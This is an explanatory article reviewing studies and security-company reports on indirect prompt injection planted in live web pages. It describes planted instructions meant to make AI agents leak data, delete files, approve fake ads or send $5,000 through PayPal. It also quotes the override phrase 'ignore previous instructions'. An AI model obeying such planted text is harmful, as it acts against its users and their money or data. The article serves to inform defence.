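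Most of what Google found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and harmless guidance for summaries. A few pages were meant to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages that represents, and the archive it searched leaves out most social media.

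In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had written about 81% of them. The rest came from people who posted job adverts, comments and similar material on someone else's site. In the wider collection, which also drew on two other search services, the most common template was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers.

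In another 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed the instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A developer can therefore lose some protection by stripping a page down to its text before the model reads it.

Security companies describe the threat in stronger terms. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported that attackers were actively using planted instructions as weapons, and listed 12 cases and 22 techniques. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advert checker approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working checker. Other pages contained instructions telling an agent to buy running shoes, take out a subscription or send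 $5,000 through PayPal. But the most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Sewani considers the attacks "actively weaponized" and writes that each one ends in a real-world action, but doesn't identify any victim or any agent that obeyed. One of the ten instructions is to write a poem about corn, and another is to provide a secret key and not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the prize in a hacking exercise.

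Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the same $5,000 PayPal page, so adding their totals would count it twice. Both companies sell protection against these attacks.

Some attacks seem to come from more serious criminals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. Even if hostile pages are rare across the web, that offers little protection when they appear at the top of a search the agent is likely to make.

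The other reports include no confirmed victims, but that is only mildly reassuring. Web surveys can detect hidden text on a page, but they can't show what happened inside the agents that read it. A company whose agent leaked a file might never find out, or might never disclose the leak.

The surveys also tend to miss the best attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found that 99% of the planted text tried to override the AI's task directly. That figure must largely reflect the search terms. An injection written like an office policy would rarely match those terms, and a page that lists a false airline support number contains no instruction to find. Yet false support numbers led to the best-documented losses so far.
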